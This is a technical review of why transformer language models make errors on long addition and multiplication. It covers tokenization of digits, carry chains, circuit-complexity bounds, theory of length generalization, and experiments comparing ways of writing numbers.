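# Why language models that read numbers digit by digit still make multi-digit arithmetic errors

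## How models read numbers and what long arithmetic requires

Large language models are neural networks that learn to continue a text one piece at a time. Some now contribute to research mathematics, but models are still unreliable at exact arithmetic on long numbers when they have to answer without a calculator, code or written working. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro pairs of random numbers up to 100 digits long and asked for only the sum. Every model that could not run code scored well below 100% on the longer numbers.

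Language models make arithmetic errors whether they read numbers in groups of digits or one digit at a time. Many models read groups of up to three digits, and each group reaches the network as a single symbol, which hides the digits inside it. This is a popular explanation for the errors, but it doesn't cover models that read every digit separately, such as Gemma 3 in the same test. What limits these models is less obvious, and explaining it requires knowing how a model takes in a number and what a long sum or product involves.

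### Tokens, layers and position

A tokenizer cuts text into the units that a language model reads and writes, as *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) defines it. These units, called tokens, can be words, pieces of words, groups of digits, single digits or single bytes. Each distinct token has an ID, which picks out a row in a table of learned vectors. The ID does not encode a number's digits or value. If 985 and 986 are both tokens, the model has to learn in training that they share two digits and differ by one.

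Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer sends the vectors through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention gives every token a weighted mix of information from other tokens, and a small network then processes each result separately. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes left-to-right models, in which a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Each run through the stack, called a forward pass, produces one output token, which is added to the text before the next pass begins.

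The size of the output token determines how many digits the model must compute in one forward pass. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) illustrates this with 347 + 231 = 578. A model with a token for 578 must compute all three digits in one pass. A model that writes single digits has three passes, and in training it gets a separate correction for each digit. The number of layers per pass is the same in either case, whether the operands have two digits or a hundred.

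Attention by itself also ignores the order of tokens. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) explains that shuffling the input tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way and otherwise leaves them unchanged. Attention alone therefore could not distinguish 47 from 74. Positional encodings supply the missing order. Absolute encodings add a vector to each token for its position, while relative encodings adjust the attention between two tokens according to the distance between them. Rotary encoding (RoPE), which *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) describes as popular in large open models, rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that grows with position, so the comparison depends on distance.

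Some designs leave out positional encoding. A token in a left-to-right model attends only backwards, so the text before it already gives some clue to its position. *TRA* (2025) includes a transformer without positional encoding among its baselines. Other designs use the encoding in only some layers. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model that repeats a pattern throughout its layers, with three that use RoPE followed by one with no positional encoding.

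These position encodings count tokens from the start of the text or between two tokens, whereas place value depends on a digit's distance from the end of the number. The 4 in 4728 stands for thousands because three digits follow it, but a left-to-right model has not reached those digits when it processes the 4, so it has to work out the place value at a later token. Numbers longer than any in training also combine tokens with positions in ways that the training texts did not. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* identifies this as an obstacle to length generalization, the ability to answer correctly when operands are longer than any in training.

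### One number under four schemes

Tokenizers differ a good deal in how they split numbers. The table shows how the four schemes that matter here split a seven-digit number and the parts of the sum 9985 + 27 = 10012. A dot marks a boundary between tokens.

| Scheme | 1234567 | 9985 | 27 | 10012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks of three from the left | 123 · 456 · 7 | 998 · 5 | 27 | 100 · 12 |
| Chunks of three from the right | 1 · 234 · 567 | 9 · 985 | 27 | 10 · 012 |
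| Single digits | 1 · 2 · 3 · 4 · 5 · 6 · 7 | 9 · 9 · 8 · 5 | 2 · 7 | 1 · 0 · 0 · 1 · 2 |
| Bytes (shown as IDs) | 49 · 50 · 51 · 52 · 53 · 54 · 55 | 57 · 57 · 56 · 53 | 50 · 55 | 49 · 48 · 48 · 49 · 50 |

A tokenizer produces chunks from the left when it scans the text and takes up to three digits at a time. Llama 3.1, for example, splits 1000000 into 100, 000 and 0 (*Broken Tokens?*, 2025). This type of tokenizer needs 1,110 number tokens, one for every string of one, two or three digits. Earlier tokenizers were less consistent. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) points out that they built their vocabulary purely from the frequency of character sequences, so 710 might have its own token while 711 was split into pieces.

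Chunking from the right fixes the place value of each token. The last token always holds the hundreds, tens and units, and the one before it holds the thousands and up. Sirovatka and colleagues give this as their reason for choosing it for Trinity Large. In *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat the choice between single digits and chunks as roughly a choice between base 10 and base 1000. The comparison is exact for chunks from the right but not for chunks from the left, whose place values depend on the length of the number. For example, the chunks in 123 · 456 · 7 have the weights 10,000, 10 and 1, but adding a digit to the end (123 · 456 · 78) changes them to 100,000, 100 and 1.

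Single-digit schemes need only ten number tokens. Among widely used models, Qwen models split every digit and newer Llama models do not, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). Byte-level models also read digits separately. *Back to Bytes* (Moryossef, Meister and colleagues, 2025) proposes a tokenizer whose token IDs are the byte values of the text, from 0 to 255, and an ordinary digit takes one byte. However, many recent byte-level models group neighbouring bytes into "patches" inside the network, and *Scratchpad Patching* (2026) notes that the main stack of layers then works on patches. A model can therefore read each digit separately and still process several of them as one item for most of its computation.

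When the numbers in 9985 + 27 = 10012 are split into tokens from the left, the tokens don't line up by place value. The first token of 9985 (998) covers thousands to tens, the only token of 27 covers tens and units, and the first token of 10012 (100) covers ten-thousands to hundreds. The last tokens don't line up either, because 5 covers only units while 27 and 12 cover tens and units. To add correctly, the model has to break up the tokens and regroup their digits. When the numbers are split from the right, the last tokens do line up. Adding 985 and 27 gives 1012, so 012 stays and the 1 carries over, turning 9 into 10.

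Single digits also line up by place value when counted from the end, but not when counted from the front. In 9985 + 27 = 10012, the leading 2 of 27 belongs under the 8, the third digit of 9985, and the leading 1 of the answer has no digit above it. Splitting numbers into digits thus removes the regrouping problem, but the model must still work out which digits go together. Matching digits of equal place value is called alignment.

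### Adding by columns

Once the digits are in line, the school method works from right to left. Let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be the operands' digits in column $k$, with the units as column 0. The column sum is $s_k = a_k + b_k$. With $r_{k-1}$ for the carry that arrives from the right (zero for the units), the answer digit $c_k$ and the next carry $r_k$ are

$$c_k = (s_k + r_{k-1}) \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{s_k + r_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor .$$

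Here "mod 10" keeps the last digit and the half-brackets round down. For 4728 + 3275 = 8003 the columns go as follows.

| Column | Digits | Column sum | Carry in | Total | Answer digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8 + 5 | 13 | 0 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Tens | 2 + 7 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 7 + 2 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Thousands | 4 + 3 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

A column that sums to 8 or less never sends a carry on, and one that sums to 10 or more always does. A column that sums to 9 sends a carry on only if it receives one. In this sum, both middle columns sum to 9, so the carry from the units passes through them to the thousands, forming a carry chain. Changing 4728 to 4724 removes the carry from the units, which makes the answer 7999 and changes every digit of it.

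For a person this is no trouble, because the 8 comes last. A language model that writes numbers in the usual order must produce the 8 first. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, state the difference as two lemmas. An algorithm that outputs the sum from the leading digit down needs access to every digit of both operands before it writes anything. An algorithm that starts from the units needs, at each step, only the two digits of that column and the carry. (Access as such is not what a transformer lacks, since attention reaches all the operand digits. The hard part is to combine them correctly within one pass.)

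In a carry chain, the difficulty is concentrated at the left end. Once the model has written 8, the rest of the chain follows. The 8 implies that the hundreds column produced a carry, and a column that sums to 9 produces a carry only if it receives one, so its digit is 0. By the same logic, a model that wrongly starts with 7 and stays consistent with it arrives at 7993.

Long carry chains are rare in random sums. Ten of the 100 possible digit pairs add up to 9, so two given neighbouring columns both sum to 9 about once in a hundred cases, and three about once in a thousand. A rule that predicts each carry from only the next column to the right, with a random guess when that column sums to 9, would be right about 95% of the time. High accuracy on random additions is therefore weak evidence that a model can follow a chain.

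### Multiplying by columns

Multiplication uses the same two formulas for the digit and the carry. Only the column sum changes. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write it as

$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j ,$$

that is, the sum of all products of one digit from each operand whose places add up to $k$. Take 47 × 36, with $a_1 a_0 = 47$ and $b_1 b_0 = 36$. In the units, $s_0 = 7 \times 6 = 42$, so the digit is 2 and the carry 4. In the tens, $s_1 = 7 \times 3 + 4 \times 6 = 45$, and the carry makes it 49: digit 9, carry 4. In the hundreds, $s_2 = 4 \times 3 = 12$, and the carry makes it 16: digit 6, carry 1. The last carry becomes the thousands digit, and the answer is 1692.

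Adding two numbers puts two digits in each column, however long the numbers are, but multiplying them puts more products in the middle columns as the numbers get longer. When both numbers have $n$ digits, column $k$, counting from 0 at the units, collects one product for each way of writing $k$ as $i + j$, with $i$ and $j$ between 0 and $n-1$. The count rises from one product in the units column to $n$ in the middle column, $k = n-1$, where every digit of one number is multiplied by a digit of the other, and then falls back to one. For two four-digit numbers, the counts are 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, for a total of 16 products. For two twenty-digit numbers, the middle column has 20 of the 400 products.

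Carries are also larger in multiplication. When two numbers are added, each carry is 0 or 1. In 9999 × 9999, the digit products in the middle column sum to 324, and the column receives a carry of 26 from the right and passes 35 to the left. Since each carry depends on the columns before it, Bai and colleagues stress that $c_k$ depends on all products with $i + j \leq k$. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the middle column depends on ten of the sixteen digit products.

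Writing the units digit first helps less in multiplication than in addition. In addition, the digits already written reveal the carry. If the tens digits are 2 and 7 and the answer has 0 in the tens place, a carry must have come in from the units and another must have gone out to the hundreds. In multiplication, the written digit determines the incoming carry only up to multiples of ten, so a carry of 5 would produce the same digit as a carry of 15 or 25. The model therefore has to keep the full running total in its internal vectors or recompute it for every digit.

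### Two ways to score an answer

Exact match is the share of answers in which every digit is right, while digit accuracy is the share of individual answer digits that are right. Models with the same digit accuracy can have very different exact-match scores. Suppose a model gives four answers of four digits each. If every answer has one wrong digit, digit accuracy is 12 out of 16, or 75%, and exact match is zero. If three answers are fully correct and every digit of the fourth is wrong, both measures are 75%.

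Both patterns occur in practice. Bai and colleagues trained a small transformer in the ordinary way to multiply two four-digit numbers. It got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the complete answers. If errors were independent and equally likely at each of the eight digits, about 19% of answers would be fully correct (0.81 to the eighth power), so the errors must be distributed so that almost every answer contains at least one. The three-digit addition models that Baeumel and colleagues trained, with one token per number for both the operands and the sum, showed the opposite pattern. They got 96%, 92% and 86% of the hundreds, tens and units digits right, which would give about 76% exact match if the errors were independent. The actual figure was 85% because the errors were concentrated in the same answers.

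Length also makes exact match harder to interpret. Bie and colleagues model one class of error with the formula $(1-p)^n$, where $n$ is the number of risky columns in a sum and $p$ is the chance of a slip at each. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it finishes ten steps without error in 90% of cases and a hundred steps in 37%. Exact match can therefore fall steeply with length even when the model is no worse at any single step. On hard problems, exact match can be too low to be informative, as Zhou and colleagues found with multiplication, so they used measures that give partial credit.

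### What could be going wrong

The proposed explanations for these errors predict different failures. The simplest is chunking, which groups several digits into one token and hides the individual digits from the model. If chunking were the only cause, models that read single digits would not make these errors, and the errors of chunked models should depend on where the token boundaries fall.

Errors may also come from carrying. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that both single-digit and chunked models get carries wrong because they look only one column ahead. If so, a wrong digit should usually be off by one and sit just to the left of a column that sums to 9.

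If the errors come from problems with alignment and position, the model may be adding correctly but pairing the wrong digits. Its wrong answers would then be correct sums of shifted numbers. Bie and colleagues test for this pattern, in which the model answers 555555 + 123456 with the sum of 5555550 and 123456. Errors would also be likely at lengths that training did not cover, and the model should make fewer of them if only its information about position improved.

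The network may also have too few computing steps. It produces each output digit in one pass through a fixed number of layers, but the computation a digit requires grows with the length of the operands, especially in multiplication. If this causes the errors, more layers should help, as should a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer.

The last explanation is that a network may have the capacity for a correct procedure but never learn it, because the usual training leads it to get the easy digits right and make no progress on the rest. Bai and colleagues argue this for multiplication. The key experiment keeps the network and input format fixed and changes only the training objective.

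More than one of these explanations can be true, and one intervention often affects several of the proposed causes. Singh and Strouse put commas into numbers so that the digits would be split into chunks from the right. The commas also gave the model more computation by lengthening the text, so Singh and Strouse needed extra controls with padding tokens to rule that out as the cause of the improvement. Writing the units digit first removes the need to look ahead and also spreads the carrying over several passes. A model that multiplies correctly once it writes out partial products may previously have had too few steps, or it may only have needed training that rewarded those products.

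## What theory says a transformer can compute

Theorists have shown that weights exist that let a fixed stack of layers add long numbers and, under some conditions on the network's width and numerical precision, multiply them. A limited number of computing steps therefore doesn't by itself explain the errors.

Showing that some network can get every answer right at a given length settles only the easiest of three questions. It is harder to show that a single network can do so at every length, and hardest to show that training on examples leads to that network. A proof that suitable weights exist for 50 digits does not show that any exist for 51, or that gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of weights during training, would find the weights for 50.

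### Computing all the carries at once

The school method is slow because each carry waits for the one before it. Designers of adding circuits avoid the wait with carry-lookahead, which begins by sorting the columns into those that generate a carry (a sum of 10 or more), those that pass one on (9) and those that stop it (8 or less). Let $g_j = 1$ if column $j$ generates a carry and $p_j = 1$ if it sums to 9. The carry out of column $k$ is then

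$$r_k = \bigvee_{j \le k} \left( g_j \wedge p_{j+1} \wedge \dots \wedge p_k \right),$$

where $\vee$ means "or" and $\wedge$ means "and". In words, column $k$ sends a carry if it generates one itself, or if some column to its right generates one and every column from there up to $k$ passes it on. No other carry appears in the formula, so a machine with enough parallel parts can work out all of them at the same time.

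An equivalent rule is closer to what attention does. The carry into a column depends on the nearest column to its right that does not sum to 9. The carry is 1 if that column sums to 10 or more and 0 otherwise. In 4728 + 3275, the hundreds and tens each sum to 9, so the carry into the thousands depends on the units, which sum to 13 and produce a carry of 1. An attention head that attends most strongly to the nearest column that does not sum to 9 could apply this rule in one layer, provided that earlier layers have already matched up the digits and added them.

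### What a fixed number of layers allows

Complexity theorists classify problems by the circuits that can solve them. The class AC0 contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates whose depth (the number of gates on the longest path) stays fixed as the input grows, and whose number of gates grows at most polynomially. Each AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs. Addition is in AC0 because the carry-lookahead formula has the same depth for any number of columns $n$ and needs only about $n^2/2$ bracketed terms.

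Multiplication is not in AC0, because a circuit that multiplies can also count the 1s in a string. For example, 1011 × 1111 = 1123221, and the middle digit, 3, is the number of 1s in 1011. For longer strings, extra zeros between the digits leave room for larger counts. Razborov and Smolensky proved in 1987 that AC0 circuits cannot decide whether most of the bits in a string are 1s, so they cannot multiply either. The larger class TC0 adds gates that compute this majority, and it contains multiplication.

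Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers of fixed depth and polynomial size, whose internal numbers have about $\log n$ bits, can solve only problems in TC0 in one pass. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) build on this bound in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of problems that likely fall outside TC0: evaluating nested logical formulas and tracking the order of objects through a series of rearrangements.

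Long multiplication is in TC0, so the TC0 bound cannot explain why models get it wrong. The bound also doesn't guarantee that a transformer can do it. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody knows whether transformers can compute everything in TC0. The bound also applies to any fixed depth, so a two-layer network may be too shallow for a task that some deeper network does in one pass.

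### Precision and width

Feng and colleagues prove theorems about arithmetic that fill much of this gap. They distinguish constant precision, where every internal number has the same small number of bits regardless of input length, from logarithmic precision, where the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the maximum input length. The number of layers is fixed in each cell of the table, and "width" is the length of the vector at each token.

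| Task | Constant precision | Logarithmic precision |
|---|---|---|
| Add two $n$-digit numbers | Width of order $n^2$ is enough | Fixed width is enough |
| Add $k$ numbers of up to $n$ digits | No polynomial width is enough | Fixed width is enough |
| Multiply two $n$-digit numbers | No polynomial width is enough | Width of order $n^2$ is enough |

The theorems hold for any number base and for tokens of at most $c$ digits, with any fixed $c$. They therefore apply equally to single digits ($c = 1$) and chunks of three, so at this level of theory, tokenization does not affect what a network can represent.

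The negative entries mean that, for any fixed number of layers and any polynomial limit on width, there are problem sizes at which every constant-precision network within that limit fails. The theorems don't give those sizes, so they don't directly apply to four-digit products. The intuition is that a neuron with few bits can't hold a large intermediate sum, so the network needs more and more neurons to represent it as the problem grows. Feng and colleagues count 4-bit and 8-bit formats as constant precision and 32-bit floating point as logarithmic, because real context lengths are in the hundreds of thousands at most. This is a modelling choice, since 32-bit precision is also fixed.

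In their experiments, transformers with three or five layers, trained from scratch, added two numbers of up to 32 digits with over 94% accuracy in both 32-bit floating point and bfloat16, a 16-bit format. Decimal multiplication was less accurate in bfloat16 than in 32-bit, with bfloat16 accuracy falling markedly at three digits with three layers and at four digits with five layers. Reducing the precision of Llama 3.1 8B from bfloat16 to 4-bit integers lowered its accuracy on sums of three numbers by nearly 20% as the numbers got longer.

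These results agree with the theorems but don't test them cleanly. Low precision can also make training worse, and rounding a finished model's weights to 4 bits can damage more than its arithmetic. The theorems also describe what happens as length grows, and the lengths tested are very short.

### One network for every length

The positive theorems allow a different network for each maximum length, with its own position vectors and more bits per number as $n$ grows, but a trained model has only one set of weights. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) investigate when one set can serve all lengths. They approach the question through RASP, a small programming language that other researchers introduced in 2021. RASP programs consist of operations that a transformer layer can carry out. They have no loops, because a transformer cannot run a layer an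 unlimited number of times within a pass.

RASP-L, the restricted version of RASP, also limits what a program may do with positions. A program can only compare two positions or move from one to the next or the previous, so it cannot, for instance, halve a position. This is because the position vectors a model learns for halving on texts of 20 tokens don't extend naturally to texts of 50, so the operation would need new weights at each length.

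This restriction affects addition. In 4728 + 3275, matching digits are five tokens apart because each operand has four digits and a plus sign separates them. With $n$-digit operands the distance is $n + 1$, so the model has to do arithmetic on positions to work out the distance from the length of the numbers.

Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if three conditions hold: one transformer can represent the task at all lengths, a RASP-L program can express it, and the training data are varied enough that no shorter program works on them alone. In their tests, ordinary addition failed to generalize, as predicted, with accuracy no better than chance on examples five or more tokens longer than those in training.

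They then gave the model position hints, which are letters that mark digits of equal place value. With the answer written units first, 54 + 37 = 91 becomes a5b4+a3b7>b1a9. To find the partners of a digit, the model now only has to find the same letter again. Transformers learn this kind of lookup easily, and RASP-L can express it. With hints, models generalized to longer random sums in either digit order. (If matching digits share a position label instead, even a single layer can be enough for addition.)

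The conjecture is a rule of thumb, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim that trained weights resemble the RASP-L program. Huang and colleagues turned part of it into a theorem about an idealized learner. For each $n$, this learner considers every transformer that is right on all inputs up to length $n/2$ and picks one that is nearly the simplest. Complexity here includes the number of layers, the precision and the weight sizes, plus a penalty on position-based attention between distant tokens. The learner succeeds if, for sufficiently large $n$, the chosen network is guaranteed to be right up to length $n$ and its complexity stays bounded. This happens exactly when a single algorithm solves the task at every length and uses position only to attend to a nearby token or to follow a pattern that repeats at regular intervals.

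Addition fails this condition. Huang and colleagues show that, for any algorithm of the permitted kind, when a text is split in the middle, the second half depends on only about $\log N$ bits of information from a first half of length $N$. But adding 0 to a number, as in 4728 + 0 = 4728, is a copying task, and copying an arbitrary string takes information in proportion to its length. Multiplication fails for the same reason, because multiplying by 1 is also copying.

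Adding zero involves no carries, so the obstacle this proof identifies is alignment, which would remain even if carrying took no computation. Writing the units digit first doesn't remove it, because a reversed string holds as much information as the original. Copying is easy only when every token is unique, since the model can then find its place by looking up the last token it wrote. Zhou and colleagues' models copied strings of 50 unique tokens perfectly after training on strings of up to 40, but failed when the strings used only two symbols. With single-digit tokens, any number longer than ten digits must repeat a digit, which makes this lookup ambiguous.

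Huang and colleagues' criterion matched experimental results across 17 formal languages. Models generalized to longer strings on the 13 for which the researchers had found a suitable program, and failed on the others. The criterion's guarantees assume an idealized learner that sees every short input and fits it perfectly. The failure result applies when test inputs are sufficiently longer than training inputs, which need not mean twice as long. The theorem covers transformers with learned absolute positional encodings or no positional encoding. Kraus and colleagues expect the same failure for RoPE, because later work has expressed RoPE transformers in the same formalism.

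*Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is more optimistic. It argues that a model with absolute positions, trained on $n$-digit sums, ignores all digits beyond the $n$th. With relative positions, or positions that count place value, the model should handle longer sums except when $n - 1$ neighbouring columns all sum to 9, which has a probability below $1/10^{n-1}$. The proof sketch computes each answer digit from the operand digits in its own column and the columns to the right, so it assumes the model can already match up the columns. If something else provides that alignment, the result is a reasonable account of the remaining difficulty. The probability also applies to each answer digit separately, and a much longer sum has many places where such a run of 9s could occur.

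There is no such result for multiplication. The rule for adding a column of digits is the same at every position, but the number of digit products in a multiplication column depends on the column's position.

### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

In *ALTA*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) built a network that adds numbers of any length. ALTA is a programming language with a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. Unlike RASP, it allows loops, which it implements by applying the same layer repeatedly. Their addition program uses relative positions and takes $N + 2$ layers to add numbers of up to $N$ digits. The compiled network correctly answered every sampled sum of numbers with 1 to 50 digits.

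This proves that suitable weights exist for a network whose depth grows with the problem, so it doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, whose condition requires a fixed number of layers. In *ALTA*, Shaw and colleagues also removed every rule from the program that sums of up to three digits do not require, and the reduced program still added numbers of any length. Training examples with short sums therefore contain enough information to determine this particular algorithm.

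Even when a transformer can represent an algorithm that solves a task, ordinary training may settle on a different one. Shaw and colleagues tested this on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s. A step-by-step algorithm solves parity at every length, and networks with enough repeated layers could have learned it from strings of up to 20 bits. But every variant they trained in the usual way behaved like a program that counts the 1s in a single layer, and failed on strings with more 1s than it had seen in training. On another task, which maps commands to sequences of actions, models with up to 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers generalized no better than shallower ones.

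### Long carry chains in random sums

The algorithm a model learns depends on its training data, and random sums are poor data for learning to carry. Of the 100 possible digit pairs, 10 sum to 9. The other 90 split evenly between sums of 8 or less and sums of 10 or more, because replacing each digit $d$ with $9 - d$ turns one kind into the other. A random column therefore generates a carry 45% of the time, passes on an incoming carry 10% of the time, and stops an incoming carry 45% of the time.

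For a carry to travel through $L$ columns, one column must generate it and the next $L$ must all sum to 9. The probability of this at a given place is $0.45 \times 10^{-L}$, and an $n$-digit sum has $n - L$ such places. The expected number of chains of at least this length is

$$0.45\,(n - L)\,10^{-L}.$$

Each additional column makes a carry chain ten times rarer, so numbers must be about ten times as long for the longer chain to be as likely to appear. The longest chain in a random sum of $n$-digit numbers therefore grows only like $\log_{10} n$. The table gives the share of random sums with at least one carry that passes through one, two or three columns.

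| Digits per operand | At least 1 column | At least 2 columns | At least 3 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 60% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 99% | 36% | 4.3% |

A model that looked only three columns ahead for a carry, and guessed when each of those columns summed to 9, would get about one digit in 2,000 wrong. It would still answer about 95% of random 100-digit sums perfectly, so random sums, even long ones, mostly test whether a model lines up the digits.

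Zhou and colleagues therefore tested sums with the longest possible chain of carries, such as 381 + 619 = 1000. With position hints and the units digit first, most models solved 50-digit sums of this kind once their training lengths exceeded 40. Models that wrote the leading digit first solved none, although they had generalized on random sums. A RASP-L program for the usual order exists, but it is much longer than the one for reversed order, and a shortcut rarely gives a wrong answer on random training sums. When Zhou and colleagues instead picked each training sum's chain length evenly between zero and the length of the sum, models generalized in the usual order too, so the network could already represent the procedure.

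### Theory from 2025 and 2026

Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) studied which solution training selects. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, they trained a single attention head to copy the token at a fixed distance, using texts of 8 to 16 tokens. At 48 tokens, the head was right 83% of the time with RoPE but only about 7% of the time, near chance, with learned absolute positions. They prove that a RoPE head applies the distance it learned to every longer text. A fixed distance is wrong for addition in its plain format, because the distance between matching digits grows as the numbers get longer.

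In *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, Han, Chai and Wang (2026) prove that a head guided only by relative position transfers to longer texts only if the distance it needs settles on a single value, which rules out copying and reversing. They exclude addition from the theorem because its targets also depend on which digits the tokens contain. According to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), a network without a length-independent algorithm can still represent a task up to some length, but each increase in length requires a larger model or larger weights.

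In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) find that the number and length of training examples matter separately. They derive a threshold length for fixed-precision transformers without positional encoding. If two such networks agree on all texts up to that length, they agree on all texts. If the examples are shorter than the threshold, adding more does not guarantee agreement on longer texts. Around the threshold, lengthening the examples can be exponentially more efficient than adding more of them. Ordinary addition is beyond these networks, because they are equivalent to finite-state machines and cannot store an operand of unlimited length. Still, the principle resembles what happened with carry chains, where models needed examples that showed the rare behaviour.

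Writing out intermediate steps does not automatically let a model handle longer numbers than it was trained on. *A Theory for Length Generalization in Learning to Reason* (Xiao and Liu, 2024) gives a sufficient condition for chains of thought to generalize to longer problems, which is that a fixed number of short windows of text is enough to identify the symbols the next step uses. The straightforward ways of writing out addition and multiplication fail this condition, but reformatted versions meet it, and a plain transformer trained on those versions generalized perfectly.

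Kraus and colleagues also show that, with a fixed vocabulary, a chain of thought that is guaranteed to generalize to longer problems cannot solve anything outside TC0, even though chains of thought in general can. This limit arises from difficulty with two operations, copying arbitrary strings and finding the latest value of something the model has written down several times. The limit does not rule out multiplication, but long multiplication with a running total requires both operations. Their solution is to give every position its own "signpost" token and to record each change of value. This generalizes the position hints used for addition, but the number of distinct signposts has to grow with the length of the problem.

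## Controlled comparisons of chunked, single-digit and byte input

The theorems on fixed-depth transformers show that suitable weights exist for both single-digit and chunked input, but training may find them more easily for one than for the other. To measure any difference, researchers keep the network and the sums the same and change how they split the numbers into tokens.

Changing how numbers are split into tokens always changes other things too. Splitting 1234567 into digits gives seven tokens instead of three, so the model makes more forward passes to write the number and gets more corrections in training. Each number token also appears far more often in training, and digits of equal place value are further apart. Any of these changes can cause a difference in accuracy between two tokenizers.

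### Digits with and without place-value markers

Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, ran an early experiment of this kind on T5, a transformer pretrained on ordinary text. They fine-tuned the 220-million-parameter version on 1,000 additions, phrased as questions such as "What is 52 plus 148?", and compared seven ways of writing the numbers. Training and test numbers had the same maximum length, which went up to 30 digits. Scores are the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one, averaged over five training sets.

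| Notation | 832 becomes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 832 | Barely learns two digits; zero from five digits |
| Spaces | 8 3 2 | Falls with length; zero at 15 digits |
| Underscores | 8_3_2 | Falls with length; zero at 15 digits |
| Spaces and leading zeros | 0 8 3 2 | About 20% at 15 digits |
| Words | eight hundred thirty-two | 40–60% from 5 to 15 digits; fails from 20 |
| Powers of ten | 8 100 3 10 2 | Close to 100% up to 15 digits |
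| Exponents | 8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0 | Close to 100% up to 15 digits |

The ordinary notation did so badly partly because T5's tokenizer splits numbers irregularly. It might split 132 into 1 and 32 but 232 into 23 and 2, so the model has to learn case by case how many digits a token holds. Newer tokenizers that split numbers into regular chunks of three digits don't have this problem, so the result is weak evidence about them.

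Putting spaces between digits, as studies of multiplication also do, gives each digit its own token. This greatly improved accuracy, but it still fell to zero at 15 digits. The exponent notation also gives each digit its own token, and adds a marker for its place value. At 15 digits, the markers raised accuracy from zero to nearly 100% with the same network and the same number of examples. Both notations show the model every digit, so hidden digits cannot explain that gap. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that without markers the model has to count the digits to the right of each digit to find its place value, which gets harder as numbers grow. The results with leading zeros fit this account. The zeros put digits of equal place value in the same position in every example, and they worked better than plain spaces on numbers longer than 12 digits.

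The markers also lengthen the text, which gives the network extra passes between answer digits. Underscores partly control for this because they add tokens without indicating place value, and the model failed at the same length with underscores as with spaces. The control is only partial because a marker like 10e14 may take several tokens. The markers don't make carrying easier, since the model still has to write the leading digit first, but the test sums were random and so rarely had long carry chains.

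The notation hardly mattered with enough data. After ten million examples, T5 exceeded 99.9% accuracy on sums of up to 30 digits in almost every notation, and it was wrong on only 2.1% of sums in the ordinary notation. The models that failed in the table therefore failed because they could not learn the task from 1,000 examples. With longer training and exponent markers, models of every size from 60 million to 3 billion parameters scored at least 99.8% on addition of numbers of up to 60 digits.

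Markers did not solve length generalization, however. Models of up to 3 billion parameters trained on 15-digit numbers scored zero on 20-digit numbers. After training on up to 50 digits, the largest model got 98.8% of 60-digit sums right, but the 770-million-parameter model got only 44%. Writing the units digit first, which should make carrying easier, lowered the smaller model's accuracy to 0.3%.

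In one wrong answer to a 60-digit sum, a model trained on up to 30 digits wrote the markers correctly from 10e60 down to 10e38. It then jumped to 10e27, skipping ten place values, and continued correctly to the end. Counting down the markers involves no carrying or arithmetic on the digits, so this was purely a failure to keep track of position.

### Base 10, base 100 and base 1000

Zhou and colleagues varied chunk size more systematically in their comparison of numeral systems (a separate study from the one on RASP-L). They used five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each model learned addition or multiplication from $2^{13}$ to $2^{19}$ examples (about 8,000 to 524,000), spread evenly over operands of 1 to 10 digits. They trained some models from scratch and fine-tuned others that were already pretrained on text.

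The models received token IDs directly, in base 10, 100 or 1000, instead of using a real tokenizer. Digits were chunked from the right, which avoids the misaligned boundaries that chunking from the left produces, so the comparison tests only how many digits share a token.

Among the models trained from scratch, those using base 10 needed less data to reach a given accuracy in both addition and multiplication than those using the other two bases. The gap remained in larger models. As the amount of data grew, accuracy on addition levelled off for all three bases, while base 10's lead in multiplication increased.

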